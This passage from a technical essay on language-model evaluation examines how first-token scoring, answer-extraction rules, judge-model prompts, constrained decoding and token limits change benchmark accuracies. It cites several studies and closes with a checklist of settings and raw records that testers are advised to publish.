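Many testers now ask a second language model to judge the reply, which can bring the first-token problem back. In *Scoring the Wrong Question*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined OpenCompass, a widely used evaluation program. In 27 of its 131 judge-model configurations, the prompt quotes a question with lettered options, and the program reads the judge's first "A" or "B" as the verdict. If the judge answers the quoted question with one of those letters instead of grading the reply, the program records that answer as a grade.

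### One model, four baselines

Garcia's counting study shows how far these choices can move a score. It reports four greedy-generation accuracies for the unmodified Qwen3-8B on entity counting:

| Run | Prompts | Length limit | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main comparison | 600, "instruct-matched" | 8 tokens by default | 7.2% |
| Early run | 300, without the chat format | 8 tokens | 38.8% |
| Diagnostic run | 2,000 | 8 tokens | 25.5% |
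| Longer replies | 900, without the chat format | 15 tokens | 0.1% |

Garcia warns against comparing these rows, since the prompts and settings differ. The last row is still surprising, because it has the highest token limit and the lowest score. If the grader takes the first integer in the reply, raising the limit from 8 to 15 tokens can make a right answer wrong only where the shorter limit had cut a number such as 41 down to 4, so something else must have changed.

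The extraction rule probably caused this result. In Garcia's breakdown of the errors from the 15-token run with the probe's boost applied, 83.5% were replies in which other tokens came before the digit. A reply of a newline and then "4" would apparently have counted as an error. In the diagnostic run, the first token was never a digit, so the same rule would have given 0% there too. Garcia's explanation is that the model began with text such as "Let's see, I need to count" and ran out of tokens. That may also have happened, but it fits poorly with the diagnostic run, where a digit nearly always appeared within eight tokens.

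The choice of grading rule also affects how effective the boost appears. The boost scored 72.4% in the 15-token run, with 248 of 900 replies marked wrong. About 207 of those contained a digit that came too late to count, so accepting the first integer anywhere in the reply could have raised the score to as much as 95.4%. The preprint also reports the 72.4% in two places with different baselines, which gives a gain of 72.3 points over 0.1% or 33.6 points over 38.8%.

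In the chat format, the first-token figure was 22% on 300 counting prompts, compared with 91% for full replies. Garcia attributes the difference to the reasoning the model writes before the count.

The 22% is ambiguous because one table defines it as the share of replies whose first token is a digit, while elsewhere the preprint calls it first-token digit accuracy. In a related test, shuffling the retrained digit rows gave 11.1%, the chance level for nine digits. This suggests that the scorer compared only the digits. If so, far fewer than 22% of replies may have opened with a digit. Reasoning may not explain all of the 91%, because on the natural-language prompts the model scored 88.7% in the chat format with a limit of 15 tokens, which leaves little room to reason.

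### When the first token and the reply disagree

For multiple-choice questions, a tester can compare the letter with the highest first-token score with the option the model goes on to choose in writing. *My Answer is C* did this for six chat models, instructing them to give only a single letter. On MMLU, the results were:

| Model | Items where the two disagree | Accuracy, written answer | Accuracy, first token |
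|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x7B | 9.0% | 66.3% | 65.9% |
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 10.2% | 53.6% | 53.2% |
| Llama 2 70B | 13.2% | 55.6% | 53.9% |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 15.1% | 52.0% | 51.2% |
| Llama 2 13B | 35.3% | 47.6% | 40.2% |
| Llama 2 7B | 51.4% | 41.0% | 34.9% |

The accuracies don't show most of the disagreement between the two methods. Mixtral's two scores differ by 0.4 points, but the two methods gave different answers on 9% of the items. Similar accuracies are therefore not enough for a tester who needs to know what the model chose on each item, for example to study its errors.

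On 414 opinion-survey questions, disagreement between the first-token choice and the written answer reached 66.2% for Llama 2 7B. One reason was that first-token scoring can always produce a letter, even when the written reply is a refusal. Another was the example in the prompt. When it ended in "Answer: C", the first-token choice was C about 85% of the time for Llama 2 70B, while the written answers were spread more evenly. For five of the six models, written answers were also more consistent than first-token choices when the order of the options changed.

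Cappelletti and colleagues later confirmed that the problem varies greatly between models. On MMLU, the top token in the full vocabulary was a valid option letter 9.5% of the time for Llama-3.1-8B, 10.7% for Phi-4-14B and 85.9% for Qwen-2-7B. Starting the reply with an answer prefix raised these rates to 99.3%, 41.2% and 97.0%. Even when the top token is a valid letter, it may not be the model's answer, as in their example "A possible answer could be C", where "A" is only an article.

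They also compared first-token scoring after a prefix with written answers graded by other models. On three benchmarks, the prefix method often did as well or better. The comparison uses total accuracies, so it does not show that the two methods chose the same options. Some of the prefix method's advantage may come from mistakes by the graders.

Guo and colleagues compared the model's most probable letter with its greedy reply, and found both perfect agreement and almost complete disagreement within the same family of models. When they gave three Qwen3 models 240 reading-comprehension questions each, the two agreed on every item where the reply contained a recognisable answer.

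In the other task, the model had to forecast how many of 100 readers would answer a question correctly, choosing from 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90. The prompt quoted the question, including its instruction to answer with A, B, C or D. Qwen3-4B's top token was a letter on 118 of 120 prompts and was never the start of a forecast. The five permitted numbers had a median total probability of about 10⁻¹⁵. In one example, the model wrote "A", a line break and "50", answering the quoted question before giving its forecast.

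Restricted scoring at the first token still returned a forecast for every item, but the forecasts predicted the reader's success no better than chance, with a mean AUC of 0.493 across the three Qwen3 models. Starting the reply with "Out of 100 such readers, about" raised the AUC to 0.615. Deleting the quoted instruction also stopped these models from beginning with a letter. This is good evidence that the instruction caused the problem, so a low mismatch rate on ordinary questions doesn't predict a low rate on a prompt that contains a second question.

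### Masking every disallowed token

Instead of searching a free reply for an answer, software can prevent the model from writing anything else. Constrained decoding does this by changing the logits at every step:

masked logit(v) = logit(v) if v is allowed at this step, and −∞ otherwise

A logit of −∞ gives a probability of zero. The set of allowed tokens changes as the reply grows. If the required format is one digit, the first step allows only digits and the second allows only the token that ends the reply. More complex formats such as JSON, a common notation for structured data, need a grammar to determine which tokens may come next.

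When the answer is a single digit, greedy decoding with a mask gives the same answer as restricted scoring. When Garcia masked everything except digits, the unmodified Qwen3-8B scored 14.2%, close to its 13.7% under restricted scoring. The model with retrained digit rows scored 59.2%, up from 0% in free generation.

A mask can also change the result when answers are longer than one token. Suppose the allowed answers are "Paris" and "The Hague", and the model is about to write "The answer is Paris". The mask permits "The" because it begins an allowed answer, and then permits only " Hague". If "The" has a probability of 0.6 and " Hague" would follow it with a probability of 0.01 without the mask, the whole answer has a probability of 0.006. Greedy decoding with the mask still returns "The Hague", even if "Paris" has a probability of 0.3. Comparing the probabilities of the whole answers would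 return "Paris".

Allowing whitespace before the answer can help. *Lost in Space* (Hamilton and Mimno, 2025) tested eight instruction-tuned models on rating pairs of texts in several formats, such as a number from 1 to 5. Permitting a space before the answer improved performance, measured mainly as the correlation with human labels, by 5% to 10%. The Llama, Gemma and Qwen families benefited, but Phi-3 did not. Starting the reply with a line break also helped those three families, and the space made no clear difference when the line break was present.

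Hamilton and Mimno suggest that models have learned poorer representations for tokens without a leading space. This cannot be the whole explanation for digits in Llama 3.1 and Qwen, whose tokenizers keep the space separate from the number. For these models, the mask more likely blocked a space that normally comes before the number.

A format can also block wording that the model would have used to reach the right answer. Schall and de Melo (2025), in *The Hidden Cost of Structure*, compared free-form replies with JSON replies on SQuAD, where the answer is a phrase from a given passage. The table includes seven of their eleven models.

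| Model | Free reply | JSON |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, base | 42.5% | 59.6% |
| Llama 3 8B, instruction-tuned | 75.1% | 72.7% |
| Mistral 7B, base | 64.7% | 71.5% |
| Mistral 7B, instruction-tuned | 81.1% | 73.7% |
| OLMo 7B, base | 72.0% | 38.0% |
| OLMo 7B, instruction-tuned | 59.4% | 50.6% |
| Phi-3, instruction-tuned | 72.8% | 63.2% |

All six instruction-tuned models in the study did worse with JSON, by 2.4 to 11.3 points. Schall and de Melo attribute this to the format pushing models away from the wording they would otherwise produce and towards less probable tokens. The metric may exaggerate the loss, because it counts a reply as correct if the right phrase appears anywhere in it, which favours longer unconstrained replies. On SQuAD, only two of the five base models did better with constraints, and the other three lost between 17 and 34 points, although Schall and de Melo conclude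 that base models often benefit from constraints.

On MMLU, nine of the eleven models scored within five points of their usual accuracy, while Llama 3 8B Instruct and Phi-3 lost 12 to 13 points. This test only imitated constrained decoding. It placed the opening of a JSON answer before the options and compared the options' log-likelihoods.

Constraints are most useful when a small change to the prompt has broken the format. In *Token Constraint Decoding Improves Robustness on Question Answering for Large Language Models*, Yao, Chen and colleagues (2025) added a space after "Answer:" and graded the replies by exact match. Accuracy on CommonsenseQA fell from 62.1% to 34.3% for Llama 3.2 3B and from 43.0% to 0% for Gemma 3 1B. The two models recovered to 56.1% and just over 40% when the prompt also listed the permitted outputs and the decoder penalised all others, but listing the outputs without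 the penalty was not enough.

Their decoder differs from an ordinary mask. It subtracts a penalty γ from the probability of each disallowed token, adds up the results over all the steps, and picks the token with the highest total:

score(v) = Σ (p(v) − γ if v is disallowed, or p(v) if v is allowed), summed over the steps

A probability cannot exceed 1, so a penalty of 1 always lets the allowed tokens win, but a smaller one may not. If a newline has a probability of 0.99 and the best letter has 0.005, a penalty of 0.8 lowers the newline only to 0.19, which is still higher than the letter. Gemma's accuracy started near zero and rose most sharply when the penalty reached 1. Yao and colleagues suggest that Gemma benefits from a penalty on overconfidence. A simpler explanation is that a disallowed token had nearly all the probability, and only the full penalty could bring it below the allowed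 tokens.

### How much this matters for reasoning models

When a model writes at length before answering, its first token may hardly affect whether the final answer is right. *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026) tested this by forcing a model to start with each of its 20 most probable first tokens and then letting it continue. On GSM8K, the instruction-tuned Gemma4-31B gave the most probable token a probability of 0.995 and the 20th only about 3 in 10 million, yet final-answer accuracy was nearly the same for all 20. For the base version of the model, accuracy fell as the first token's rank got lower. GSM8K is probably easy for a model of this size, so the effect might be larger on harder problems.

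The wording of the prompt also seems to matter less than it once did. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs benchmarks independently, tried different prompts and temperatures on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions with four options each. The model was gpt-oss, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI. Its average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, and the differences were not statistically significant. With 198 questions and an accuracy of 77%, the standard error of a single run is:

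√(0.77 × 0.23 / 198) = 0.030

That is 3 points, so two runs could easily differ by 6 points by chance. Epoch AI saw variation of this size when it repeated the same setup. The comparison rules out a collapse like Gemma 3 1B's, but it could miss a real effect of a few points. It also covers only one model family on one benchmark.

Length limits are a bigger risk for these models. According to Epoch AI, the 120-billion-parameter version of gpt-oss needs more than 32,000 tokens for a proper evaluation on GPQA-Diamond, and some companies that host the model allow fewer. Other hosts returned empty or truncated replies before reaching the limit. If a grader counts empty or truncated replies as wrong, the model's score depends partly on the host.

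Some tests use both first-token scores and written replies. *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following* (2026), which studies small models, restricts the first token to the option letters for multiple-choice questions and takes the last number from a written reply for mathematics. *MORABLES* could not score first tokens for the reasoning models o3-mini and DeepSeek R1 because it could not get their log-probabilities.

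Some tools that estimate a model's confidence also still use first-token scores. Guo and colleagues tested a default method in one such library, lm-polygraph. The method shows a model its own answer and reads the probability of the token "True". With reasoning mode off, three Qwen3 models usually gave more probability to an option letter or label. The estimate did no better than chance at identifying correct answers on MMLU, and worse than chance on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions. Scoring the prompt's own labels after an answer prefix raised the average AUC to 0.632 on MMLU and 0.868 on TriviaQA.

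Generating a newline first is unlikely to affect a current reasoning model's score much if the model is graded on its complete reply. Truncation and failed extraction deserve more attention. The first token still matters when a tester turns reasoning off, sets a very short output limit, or reads a judgement or confidence score directly from the logits.

### What to publish

Another tester can reproduce or correct an accuracy figure only with the settings and raw records behind it:

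| Item | Details to include |
|---|---|
| Prompt | The exact text after the chat template, including trailing spaces, line breaks, solved examples and any answer prefix |
| Model | Version, numerical precision, hosting company and reasoning setting |
| Decoding | Temperature, random seed, number of runs, and any mask or grammar |
| End of the reply | Token limit, stop strings, and whether the limit includes reasoning tokens |
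| Extraction | The code, the order of its searches, the accepted spellings, and the treatment of replies with no recognisable answer |
| Judge model, if used | Its version, full prompt and raw replies |
| Each item | The correct answer, the unedited reply, the reason it ended, the extracted answer and the grade |
| First-token scores, if available | The top token, the total probability of the answer set and both margins |
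| Failures | Separate counts of empty replies, truncated replies, failed requests, refusals and replies without a recognisable answer |

The unedited replies are the most useful of these records, because another tester can apply a different extraction rule to them without running the model again. They should include leading whitespace and any text that the grader removes. A generous token limit and few stop strings make the replies more useful, because a grader cannot recover text that the model never wrote and can trim any excess later.
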